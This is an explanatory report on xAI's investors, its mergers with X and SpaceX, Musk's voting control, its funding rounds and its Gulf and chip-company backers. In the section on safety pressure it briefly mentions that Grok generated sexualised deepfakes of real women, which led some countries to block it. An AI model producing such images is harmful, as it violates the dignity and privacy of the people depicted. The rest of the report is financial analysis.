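# xAI's investors, its merger with X, and Elon Musk's control of the company

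## xAI, its owners and the ways money can buy influence

xAI is the artificial intelligence laboratory that makes Grok, a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk, who also heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded it in 2023. It merged with Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026 and listed its own shares on the Nasdaq exchange that June, so xAI is now one division of a very large public company.

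xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026). Musk said in October that it would become SpaceXSI, but gave no date. "xAI" is still the simplest name for the laboratory in all these periods.

### What xAI makes and who runs it

Much of the public information about xAI's finances comes from the prospectus that SpaceX had to file before selling shares to the public. SpaceX filed the first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 20 May and a fuller one, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 1 June. The amendment reports xAI and X together as SpaceX's "AI segment", which has three parts: computing, Grok and X.

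xAI sells Grok by subscription to individuals, businesses and government agencies, and sells developers access for use in their own software. A separate system, Imagine, generates pictures and video. X gives Grok an audience and a constant supply of fresh posts to draw on. By SpaceX's estimate about 550 million people a month were using Grok or X at the end of March 2026, and about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. The computing part consists mainly of the Colossus data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI trains its models there, and it also rents capacity to competitors. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put the segment's revenue at $7.56 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's, and listed computing leased to Anthropic and Google among its sources.

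That revenue is recent. In 2025 the segment took in $3.2 billion, lost $6.4 billion from operations and spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment, about four times its revenue. A business in that position depends on outside money, so it's reasonable to ask what the people who provide it get to decide.

Musk runs xAI and is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Few of the senior people who built xAI with him remain, which left investors with fewer people other than Musk to raise concerns with. All 11 of the co-founders he recruited had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Earlier that month, Musk had said that xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. The general counsel and the finance chief had also left, according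 to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, left in July 2025 and had no successor by February 2026.

### Who has owned xAI

xAI has changed owners twice, and Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. SpaceX's accountants treated the two mergers as deals "between entities under common control", which is why the prospectus shows the three companies' past results as if they had always been one business. Both deals were paid for in shares, so investors in the company being bought ended up holding stock in the buyer. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, covered the second deal on the day of the announcement. The latest turn is a merger that failed: SpaceX and Tesla broke off talks on 7 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger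 talks over valuation deadlock* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who owned xAI afterwards | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI | Musk and, as it raised money, private investors | SpaceX prospectus |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI acquires X | The same holders, plus X's former shareholders | SpaceX prospectus; Gerut |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | SpaceX, whose shareholders now include xAI's | SpaceX prospectus; The Next Web |
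| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX lists on Nasdaq | SpaceX, now open to any buyer of its shares | Reuters |
| December 2026 | Talks on merging SpaceX with Tesla end | SpaceX, worth about $1.79 trillion, with Musk holding over 80% of the votes | Reuters |

### How ownership and votes come apart

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. An ordinary or "common" share usually carries a vote and a claim on whatever value is left after the company has paid everyone else. The number of votes doesn't have to be proportional to the size of the claim, though people often assume it is.

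A hypothetical company, Lantern, has 10 million common shares. The founder holds 4 million shares with ten votes each, and early investors hold the other 6 million with one vote each. The founder owns 40% of Lantern but casts 40 million of its 46 million votes, or 87%. The investors paid for most of the company but can't outvote the founder, even if they all vote together.

Now Lantern needs cash. A new fund agrees that the company is worth $100 million before the investment (its "pre-money" valuation), which makes each share worth $10. The fund puts in $25 million and receives 2.5 million new one-vote shares. Lantern now has its old business plus $25 million in the bank, so its valuation after the investment ("post-money") is $125 million, and the fund owns a fifth of it. Everyone else's stake has been diluted, meaning that they own a smaller fraction of the company than before, although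 nobody sold any shares.

| Holder | Ownership before | Votes before | Ownership after | Votes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | 40% | 87.0% | 32% | 82.5% |
| Early investors | 60% | 13.0% | 48% | 12.4% |
| New fund | – | – | 20% | 5.2% |

The fund has bought a fifth of the company and about a twentieth of the votes. Dilution reduces the founder's voting power, but slowly. If *f* is the founder's fraction of all shares, and nobody else has ten-vote shares, the founder keeps a majority as long as 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which means *f* must be above one eleventh, or about 9%. Lantern could sell another 31.5 million one-vote shares, more than twice as many as now exist, before the founder's votes fell to exactly half.

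SpaceX's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten, and Musk holds nearly all of Class B. Based on the share counts in the company's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up about 39% of the stock and 87% of the votes.

Even a majority of votes gives shareholders only indirect control over a company's products. Shareholders elect directors and approve certain large steps such as mergers, but they don't vote on product decisions like whether Grok should be able to edit photographs of strangers. The directors hire the chief executive, who decides what to release.

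Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares instead of common ones. If the company is sold or wound up, preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders, typically up to the price they paid for their shares. They can usually convert to common stock when that is worth more. Suppose the new fund's one-fifth stake in Lantern were preferred and the company later sold for $30 million. The fund would get back its $25 million, leaving $5 million for everyone else. With common shares, it would have received $6 million. If Lantern sold for $500 million, the fund would convert its shares and collect $100 million. Preferred shares also tend to carry negotiated rights, such as the right to block certain decisions, which can give a small holder more say than its vote count suggests.

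In January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it had put $2 billion into xAI's preferred stock as part of a $20 billion fundraising round, as Gerut reported. The Next Web put xAI's valuation in that round at about $230 billion, so Tesla's money bought less than 1% of the company. Press reports often leave out whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. The whole round bought 8.0% of xAI if $230 billion was the value before the new money, or 8.7% if it was the value after.

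Lenders get no votes, but they are entitled to interest and repayment before any shareholder is paid. A secured loan also gives the lender a claim on particular property. If Lantern borrows $50 million against its machines and stops paying, the lender can take the machines. The contract will also contain covenants, which are promises that limit what the borrower may do while the debt is outstanding. Common covenants cap further borrowing or forbid the sale of important assets. If the borrower breaks one, the lender may be able to demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. The borrower usually asks for a waiver, an agreement to overlook the breach, and the lender can ask for something in return.

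### The channels of influence

Someone who has supplied capital to a company, or might do so, can press it to change course in nine fairly distinct ways. Each depends on conditions that may or may not hold at xAI.

| Channel | What it needs in order to work |
| --- | --- |
| Votes | Enough votes to win, on a question that shareholders get to decide |
| A board seat | Someone willing to grant the seat, and other directors willing to side with its holder |
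| A contractual veto | A clause agreed when the investor paid in, covering the decision at issue |
| Information rights | A legal or contractual claim to the facts, and a second channel through which to use them |
| Refusing the next round | A company that needs money soon and can't easily get it elsewhere |
| Loan terms | A covenant that touches the conduct, or a borrower that needs a waiver or a new loan |
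| A lawsuit | A breach of a legal duty and a harm that a court will recognise |
| Selling | A buyer, and a fall in the share price that management minds |
| Public criticism | A critic whom customers, staff, regulators or other investors listen to |

An investor has the most influence just before it pays, when it can still walk away or insist on a veto. Afterward, it has little influence beyond what the contract gives it. A fund that accepted weak terms to get into a popular round can't reopen them a year later because it dislikes a chatbot's output.

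In the failed Tesla merger, the formal channels seem to have worked against Musk's wishes. He had publicly called the merger a good idea, but he owns only about a fifth of Tesla's stock, and a special committee of its board handled the negotiation. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told Reuters that this was why Tesla's side could turn the deal down. Luria also said the break might be a negotiating tactic, and the announced disagreement was over terms such as valuation, so the episode is weak evidence of how either board would treat a safety question. It does suggest that Musk's reputation alone doesn't settle matters where he lacks the voting control he has at SpaceX.

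Investors' power to refuse the next funding round is harder to judge. As a private start-up with heavy losses, xAI had to keep going back to investors, and each round gave them a chance to ask for something. SpaceX is much richer. It reported holding $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September 2026 and made a profit that quarter, but it also spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the same three months. Gerut cited forecasts that its yearly capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. If those forecasts are roughly right, SpaceX will need outside money for years, and it may bargain more with lenders than with buyers of new shares.

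Tesla shareholders have already sued Musk over Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI, The Next Web reported. They allege a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of a company's leaders to put its interests ahead of their own. But the suit is about where Tesla's money went, and the shareholders could win without changing how xAI tests Grok.

Selling shares puts less pressure on a founder who isn't selling his own. Musk signed an agreement before the listing that bars him from selling his SpaceX shares until 2027, so a drop in the price costs him no cash for now. It could still hurt the company by making its shares worth less when it uses them to pay engineers or buy other firms.

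### What pressure over safety would look like

An investor who wanted to change how xAI builds and releases models would have to ask for something more specific than "safety", so that an outsider could check whether xAI had done it. Four such requests are realistic.

First, xAI would commit to testing each new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons, and for foreseeable abuse before releasing it to the public. The investor could also ask that outside testers take part, since a laboratory in a hurry has a motive to judge its own models leniently.

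Published safety reports would let everyone else see the test results. A useful report covers what the testers tried, how often the model failed and what the company changed in response. Publishing one costs little compared with a data center, but regulators and plaintiffs can use it later, which may be one reason a company would resist.

Limits on image tools are narrower and more urgent. Some countries blocked Grok in early 2026 after it produced sexualised deepfakes (fake images) of real women. An investor could ask that Imagine and Grok refuse to undress or sexualise anyone in an uploaded photograph, for paying and free users alike.

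Delay is the most demanding request, because it means holding back a finished model until it passes the tests while competitors release theirs. It also conflicts with what Musk told staff at a company meeting in February 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), he said, "What matters is velocity and acceleration".

An investor making any of these requests could cite one public commitment. On 29 September 2026, Musk and five other technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Constantin, asks developers of frontier models to set up internal controls and outside audits. A shareholder or lender could ask xAI to name the auditor, set a date and publish the findings. The pledge is voluntary, so the force of the request would depend on the investor's leverage over the company.

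Investors can also push for less caution. Someone who bought in at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars needs rapid growth to earn a return, and may see a month of extra testing as lost sales. Giving investors more power over xAI would therefore not necessarily make it more cautious. If xAI tightens a rule, the cause could be investors, but it could also be regulators, app stores, advertisers or Musk himself. Crediting investors would require evidence that one of them asked for the change before xAI acted and had a way to press for it.

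## The share sales of 2023 to 2026 and the investors close to Musk

Between late 2023 and early 2026, xAI sold preferred shares in five rounds, Series A to E, and raised about $42 billion, counting a late purchase by Tesla. Investors therefore had at least five chances to set conditions before paying. Many of the named buyers were Musk-aligned investors, meaning funds or companies that had invested repeatedly in Musk's businesses, shared directors with them, or had personal ties to him.

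### The rounds

The first public record of this money is a Form D, the notice that a US company files with the securities regulator when it sells shares privately. Wagner (2023) reported in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* on 5 December 2023 that xAI was seeking $1 billion and had raised nearly $135 million. The minimum investment was $2 million, and buyers had already signed a binding agreement for the remaining $865 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk’s xAI is looking for $1bn in equity offering* (2023). Musk replied the next day that xAI was not currently raising money, according to an update to Chandler's *Elon Musk's xAI files with the SEC to raise $1 billion* (2023). His reply and the reports could both be true if the buyers had committed by then.

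The SpaceX prospectus lists the price and share count for every series. Series A consisted of 1 billion shares at $1.00 each, which matches the sum in the notice. Each Series A share carried ten votes, compared with one for shares in every later series. Series A shares became SpaceX Class B shares in the 2026 merger, and Musk holds nearly all of that class, so he probably bought a good part of Series A himself. X is the only holder the prospectus identifies.

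In May 2024, xAI announced a $6 billion Series B, and Musk wrote on X that the company had been worth $18 billion before the investment, Fortune (2024) reported. The prospectus lists $7.0 billion for the series, about $1 billion more than xAI announced. For Series C, xAI filed another notice, *Form D* (2024), on 5 December 2024. It raised $6 billion on 23 December, according to the encyclopedia article *xAI (company)*. Series D raised $6.4 billion in 2025, about a third of it from SpaceX.

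The largest round was Series E. On 6 January 2026 xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. It gave no valuation, but according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round*, the valuation was likely above the $230 billion first proposed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted that xAI also didn't split the total into debt and equity or give individual amounts.

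SpaceX's accounts suggest that the Series E round was almost entirely equity. At the end of 2025 investors other than SpaceX held $13.5 billion of Series E stock, so about two-thirds of the money had arrived before the announcement. In the first quarter of 2026 the combined company sold 78 million more preferred shares for $5.9 billion. The accounts don't label these as Series E, but they cost about $75 each, and the Series E price was $75.46. Together the two amounts come to $19.4 billion.

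The accounts also provide a rough check on the $230 billion figure. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it issued 443.4 million of its shares, at 0.1433 per xAI share, and paid $2.9 billion to holders who chose cash. The cash price was again $75.46 per xAI share. These figures imply that xAI had about 3.13 billion shares, worth $236 billion at that price, not counting unexercised options and unvested staff awards. The press figure was therefore close, though it is unclear whether it was meant to include the new money.

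| Round | Date | Amount | Price per share | Valuation | Named investors | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | Notice reported 5 December 2023 | $1.0 billion | $1.00 | No confirmed figure | X, with a quarter of the shares | Wagner; SpaceX |
| Series B | Announced 26 May 2024 | $6 billion announced; $7.0 billion in the accounts | $11.97 | $18 billion before the new money, stated by Musk | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Valor, Vy Capital, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, Kingdom Holding | Fortune; SpaceX |
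| Series C | 23 December 2024 | $6.0 billion | $21.65 | No confirmed figure | Fidelity, BlackRock, Sequoia, others | *xAI (company)*; SpaceX |
| Series D | 2025 | $6.4 billion | $36.56 | No confirmed figure | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Series E | Announced 6 January 2026 | $20 billion announced; about $19.4 billion in the accounts | $75.46 | About $230 billion, reported but not confirmed | Valor, Stepstone, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Baron, Nvidia, Cisco | xAI; The Decoder; SpaceX |
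| Tesla's purchase | Agreed January 2026, completed 12 March 2026 | $2.0 billion | Equivalent to $75.46 | As for Series E | Tesla | SpaceX |

Press reports counted Tesla's $2 billion as part of Series E. The accounts suggest that it was in addition to that round, because Tesla received its shares separately and the round comes to nearly $20 billion without Tesla's money.

Investors had little reason to quarrel with Musk, partly because the share price had risen so much. On paper, Series B shares bought in May 2024 were worth more than six times their purchase price by January 2026. xAI was also raising a third more than its target, so it could have done without almost any single buyer, and a buyer who threatened to stay out would have had little leverage.

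### The overlap with the Twitter purchase

Musk told the US securities regulator in May 2022 which investors had promised to help him buy Twitter. They included Sequoia, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity, Baron and an arm of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Prince Alwaleed, a large Twitter shareholder, agreed to keep a stake in the company after the purchase.

Of the seven names in the Series B announcement, counting the prince and his company Kingdom Holding separately, all but Valor had backed the Twitter deal. Only Fidelity, Baron and the Qatari fund had done so among the eight names that xAI published for Series E. xAI doesn't name every investor, so the true overlap may be larger or smaller. But the smaller share in Series E makes sense, because $20 billion was too much to raise mainly from the Twitter investors, and xAI also went to Gulf funds and chip suppliers.

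The Twitter backers also got an indirect stake in xAI without having to buy shares in it. In November 2023 Musk said that investors in X would own 25% of xAI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering*. The prospectus shows that at least part of this stake came through X itself, which held 250 million of the 1 billion Series A shares, or a quarter. The shares were priced at $1.00 each, but SpaceX doesn't disclose whether X paid in cash or something else, such as data.

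A quarter of the Series A shares was less than a quarter of the company, because founders and staff also held common stock. If Musk's $18 billion valuation and the Series B price of $11.97 are both right, xAI had about 1.5 billion shares before that round, and X's block was roughly 17% of them. X may have held other shares that don't appear in the accounts.

The arrangement gave X's investors a financial interest in xAI but no vote, since X held the shares and Musk controlled X. Neither source mentions a separate right for them to buy into later rounds. Several did buy, but that may only mean they wanted the shares.

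### Valor and Antonio Gracias

Valor Equity Partners, a private-equity firm in Chicago, has the closest ties to Musk of any outside investor in the table. Its founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, was on Tesla's board from 2007 to 2021. For eight of those years he was the lead independent director, who is supposed to act as a counterweight to management. He was a director of the solar company SolarCity from 2012 to 2016 and has been on SpaceX's board since October 2010. In May 2026 he joined the boards of two more Musk companies, Neuralink and The Boring Company. Valor also leases chips to xAI.

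The prospectus attributes 503,414,530 Class A shares, or 7.3% of that class, to Gracias through 30 Valor entities. He disclaims ownership of them beyond his own financial interest. The shares make up about 4% of all SpaceX stock but, at one vote each, carry 0.8% of the votes.

Valor probably didn't get most of this holding by backing xAI. Gracias was on SpaceX's board for more than a decade before xAI existed, and Valor funds with "Space Holdings" in their names own 186 million of the shares, or 37%, while the two with "AI" in their names own about 2 million. The source of the other funds' shares isn't clear from their names, and the prospectus doesn't separate shares that Valor bought in SpaceX from shares that it received for its xAI stock.

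At the price in the xAI merger, all these shares were worth about $53 billion. Valor manages just over $55 billion in total, according to Gracias's biography in the prospectus. The two figures may use different dates and methods, but a very large part of Valor's fortunes evidently depends on SpaceX. That gives Gracias a strong reason to care about anything that could badly damage SpaceX, including a disaster at xAI, and an equally strong reason not to fall out with Musk.

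Gracias's formal position is similarly ambiguous. He has a vote on SpaceX's board and a place on the committee that reviews executives' pay and recommends new directors, which is more than any other investor gained by buying xAI shares. But Class B shareholders fill his seat, so in practice Musk can replace him at any annual meeting. The board named five of its directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but not Gracias. I expect a private word from him would matter more than Valor's votes, but there would be no public record of it.

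### Venture firms and fund managers

Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz are Silicon Valley venture capital firms, and Vy Capital is a smaller investment firm based in Dubai. All three invested in Series B, and Sequoia invested again in Series C. Such firms often ask for a board seat when they invest in a young company. None of the three has a partner on SpaceX's board, and the prospectus doesn't say whether any had one at xAI.

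Fidelity is the only outside investor named in all three of Series B, C and E. Like Baron, which joined in Series E, it manages mutual funds for ordinary savers. Such funds regularly publish estimates of what their private holdings are worth, and a sharp cut can embarrass a company that is trying to raise money. This pressure is mild and works through the valuation, so a fund manager could worry a great deal about how xAI tests Grok and still raise the estimate of the shares' value because revenue is growing.

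None of these firms is on the prospectus's list of holders with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, which includes only Musk and Gracias. Five percent of Class A was about 347 million shares, worth $36.5 billion at the merger price, so a firm could own billions of dollars of stock without being listed. But even a holder with exactly 5% of Class A would have had only about half a percent of the votes.

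### Money from SpaceX and Tesla

SpaceX invested in xAI before buying it. According to the prospectus, xAI had issued 175.0 million Series D shares, but only 120.1 million were outstanding because SpaceX held the rest. Those 54.9 million shares made up 31% of the series and, at $36.56 each, cost about $2.0 billion. SpaceX also appears to have spent $600 million in 2025 on 11.8 million xAI common shares, or about $51 each, from an existing shareholder whom the prospectus doesn't name. The $600 million went to the seller, so it didn't fund xAI, but it let an investor cash out while xAI was still private.

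SpaceX spent about $2.6 billion on xAI stock in the two purchases. Its other shareholders had no practical way to stop this, since Musk controlled both companies. When the merger took effect, SpaceX cancelled its xAI shares and received nothing for them, because it would only have been paying itself.

Tesla was different because Musk owned only about a fifth of it and its shareholders could express a view. At the annual meeting on 6 November 2025, they voted on a shareholder proposal asking the board to authorise an investment in xAI. The proposal left the amount and form to the board, according to *Board Authorization of an Investment in xAI at Tesla Motors*, a page from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment.

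The board made no recommendation, to avoid a conflict of interest. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, had told *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors hadn't looked into xAI's finances or done the checks an investment would require, Sherwood News reported. Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises large shareholders on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal because it believed shareholders shouldn't make this decision, not because of xAI's safety record.

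Tesla shareholders cast 1.06 billion votes in favour of investing in xAI and 916.3 million against, with more than 473 million abstentions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025). The proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws treat abstentions as votes against.

| Way of counting | Share in favour |
| --- | --- |
| Votes for and against only | 53.6% |
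| Votes for and against, plus abstentions | 43.3% |
| Sherwood News's figure, on a wider base | 38% |

The wider base is probably all the shares represented at the meeting, including some whose holders cast no vote on this item. Supporters outnumbered opponents on any of these counts. There were more than twice as many abstentions as on any other proposal that day. Some abstainers may have wanted the board to study the matter first, but the vote did not record their reasons.

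The vote was only advisory, and the board went ahead. In January 2026, about ten weeks after the meeting, Tesla agreed to buy $2 billion of Series E stock. The deal needed regulatory approval, but SpaceX bought xAI before regulators gave it, so Tesla's right to xAI preferred shares became a right to SpaceX Class A shares. SpaceX issued those shares on 12 March.

Tesla's share count in the prospectus shows that it paid the same price as other Series E buyers, $75.46 per xAI share. At that price, $2 billion buys 26,504,108 xAI shares. At 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, these became 3,798,039 SpaceX shares, rounded up, and the five-for-one split in May turned those into 18,990,195, exactly the number in the prospectus. Tesla therefore paid $105.32 per SpaceX share, adjusted for the split.

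Tesla had agreed to buy preferred stock but ended up with Class A stock, which lacks preferred stock's priority. Its holding carries about 0.03% of SpaceX's votes.

Musk's other companies account for about $4.3 billion, or a tenth, of the combined total of the preferred-share money and Tesla's later purchase, counting X's block at its $1.00 price. They accounted for a larger proportion of Series D. These companies are unlikely to restrain xAI, because Musk runs them. Tesla's shareholders came closest to an independent check, but their refusal to approve Tesla's investment didn't stop it.

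### The rights that came with the shares

According to SpaceX's accounts, holders of xAI's preferred stock had the usual priority in a sale or liquidation, up to their purchase price, and the usual right to convert to common stock. They also had priority for dividends, at about 5% of the purchase price a year, but only if the board chose to pay any, which it never did.

At the end of 2025, outside holders of Series A had paid $750 million for shares with 7.5 billion votes, while outside holders of Series B to E had paid $30.9 billion for shares with about 1.2 billion votes. The later investors had supplied 98% of this money but held 13% of the preferred votes. All the preferred shares would convert into common stock if holders of enough preferred votes agreed. The accounts don't give the required percentage, but if a simple majority was enough, Series A holders could have forced the conversion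 and ended the other preferred holders' priority in a liquidation without their consent.

The same description mentions no right for any series to choose a director and no veto over xAI's decisions. This is moderately good evidence that the share terms contained neither, since a summary of voting rights would normally include them. It is weaker evidence about side letters, private agreements in which a company gives one investor extra rights. A large investor could have had one that promised regular financial reports, a seat as a board observer or advance notice of major decisions. The prospectus does not mention side letters or whether any investor asked xAI for safety information before investing.

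xAI's legal form changed during this period too. It began as a Nevada public-benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors are expected to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. By May 2024, the month of Series B, it had dropped that status, according to *xAI (company)*. A safety-minded investor might have made keeping it a condition of payment. The timing doesn't reveal whether any investor objected, or whether some preferred the change.

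Valor has one documented contract with SpaceX, the Investors' Rights Agreement of August 2020. The other parties include Google, the venture firm DFJ Growth and entities affiliated with Musk. The agreement lets holders ask SpaceX to register their shares so that they can sell them to the public. As the prospectus describes it, the agreement gives investors no say over products. It predates xAI by about three years.

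Any rights attached to xAI's preferred stock ended in February 2026, when the shares became SpaceX common stock. Buyers of Series B to E received Class A shares, the same class that anyone can now buy on Nasdaq.

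## Gulf, Saudi and chip-company investors

Several of xAI's investors wanted more than a rise in the share price. Gulf funds and companies wanted data centers in their own countries and American chips to fill them. Nvidia, whose processors xAI uses, also earns money whenever xAI buys more hardware. These investors could have influence beyond their votes, because xAI may need their chips or land as well as their money.

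### Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman

The Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with about $580 billion, has repeatedly backed Musk's ventures. One of its arms promised money for the Twitter purchase in 2022. The fund joined xAI's Series C in December 2024, according to Wamda's *Oman Investment Authority invests in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2024), and its Series E a year later. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) reported that the fund was also likely to make a large commitment when SpaceX listed. The size of its xAI investments and its current SpaceX holding don't appear to be public.

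MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investor, joined Series C and Series E as well, also for undisclosed sums, according to xAI's announcements of the two rounds. Two other Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, had bought into SpaceX in 2022, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). MGX also helped fund Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. Owning part of both xAI and Anthropic gives MGX less reason to want xAI to rush out a model to beat Anthropic, but there is no sign that MGX has pressed either company on this.

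Oman's sovereign wealth fund bought its xAI stake in December 2024, again for an undisclosed amount (Sertin, 2024, *Oman buys stake in Elon Musk’s AI company*). It already owned SpaceX shares. According to the Oman Investment Authority, the fund's president credited the deal to a "strong and constructive relationship" with Musk and linked it to the country's development plan, Vision 2040. A fund that values its access to Musk so highly would probably be reluctant to confront him over Grok.

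### Kingdom Holding

Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, Kingdom Holding, invested in both Twitter and xAI. It isn't a state fund, though Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns about 17% of it, according to EnterpriseAM. The prince and the company put $130 million into Twitter in 2011, MEED reported. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the prince kept almost 35 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the purchase price, instead of taking cash. Kingdom Holding then invested $400 million in each of xAI's Series B and Series C rounds, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI*, which described the company as the second-largest investor in X and xAI.

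After the mergers, Kingdom Holding held 42.4 million SpaceX Class A shares, or 0.34% of the company just before the listing. They were worth $6.83 billion at the end of the first day's trading, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026). Most of these shares probably came from the two xAI rounds and not from Twitter. At the prices in the SpaceX prospectus, $800 million invested in those rounds would have bought about 52 million xAI shares, which became roughly 37 million SpaceX shares after the merger and the stock split, leaving only about 5 million from all other sources.

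The prince may hold most of the old Twitter investment himself. In February 2026, Kingdom Holding valued its and the prince's combined investments in Musk's companies at $9.2 billion. The company's own SpaceX stake was worth only $4.47 billion at the end of March, Zawya reported.

On the first trading day after SpaceX's listing, Kingdom Holding's stake in SpaceX equaled almost half of its own market capitalization of $14.9 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Kingdom Holding couldn't immediately threaten to sell the whole stake, because restrictions on the shares ran for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about 9 December 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Saudi Arabian Public Investment Fund* (2026). Although Kingdom Holding was the second-largest investor in xAI, its 42.4 million shares carry less than a tenth of 1% of SpaceX's votes.

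### Humain and the Saudi wealth fund

PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centers, cloud services and AI models. PIF now owns 51% of it, and the state oil company Aramco owns the rest. Aramco agreed to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing assets, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

Humain put $3 billion into xAI's Series E and received SpaceX stock in the merger. It called itself a "significant minority shareholder". At the Series E price, $3 billion works out to about 28.5 million SpaceX shares today, or 0.2% of the company. In June, EnterpriseAM estimated that the holding could be worth up to $4 billion, which is consistent with that share count.

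PIF itself reports a much larger position. It held 154.1 million SpaceX shares, worth $23.25 billion, at the end of September 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (Ehsan, 2026), which notes that the fund hasn't confirmed how it got the shares. Before the listing, PIF owned just under 1% of SpaceX and had discussed becoming an anchor investor, a large buyer that commits early, according to CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026).

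Kingdom Holding's figures imply that SpaceX had about 12.5 billion shares before the listing, so PIF's stake of just under 1% was at most about 125 million shares. PIF could have bought the other 30 million or so in the listing for about $4 billion, which would fit Bloomberg's report that it ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of stock. But Humain's 28.5 million shares could also account for nearly all of them, if PIF counts its subsidiary's shares with its own. Adding the two holdings together may therefore count the same shares twice.

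### The Saudi data center

On 19 November 2025, at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, Musk announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. xAI would develop it with Humain and equip it with Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Musk put the first phase at 50 megawatts. Saudi Arabia's data centers had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to Hancock's *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (2026).

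The two companies signed a framework agreement, which typically sets a project's general terms and leaves the binding details to later contracts. It also covers the use of Grok across Saudi Arabia. Humain plans to build Grok into Humain One, its agent software for government and business, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Humain announced its $3 billion investment about three months after the forum and described it as building on this partnership.

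As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that construction of the xAI site had begun. Humain is building elsewhere. In September, it and its partner DataVolt started work on the first 100 megawatts of a campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, it invited bids for a 100-megawatt center in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

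Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia, also in October, by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer could be xAI, whose first phase is also 50 megawatts, but Humain didn't name the customer and has other American partners.

War has made the Gulf a riskier place to put expensive chips. Drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Humain told Bloomberg in late summer that its building program was still on schedule.

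### What the Gulf states get

Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economy by the end of the decade, and the United Arab Emirates is aiming for 40% by 2031. Both need advanced American chips to meet those targets, and the US government decides how many they can have. Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia* cites a New York Times report that doubt over Saudi access to those chips had delayed the xAI agreement. SceneNow's *xAI & Humain to Build Large-Scale GPU Data Centre Network in KSA* reports that the announcement coincided with US approval for exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

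A data center for an American laboratory is presumably easier for Washington to approve than one for a purely Saudi customer. The Emirates have since gained a trade status that lets the Abu Dhabi company G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027, but Saudi Arabia doesn't have that status yet. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

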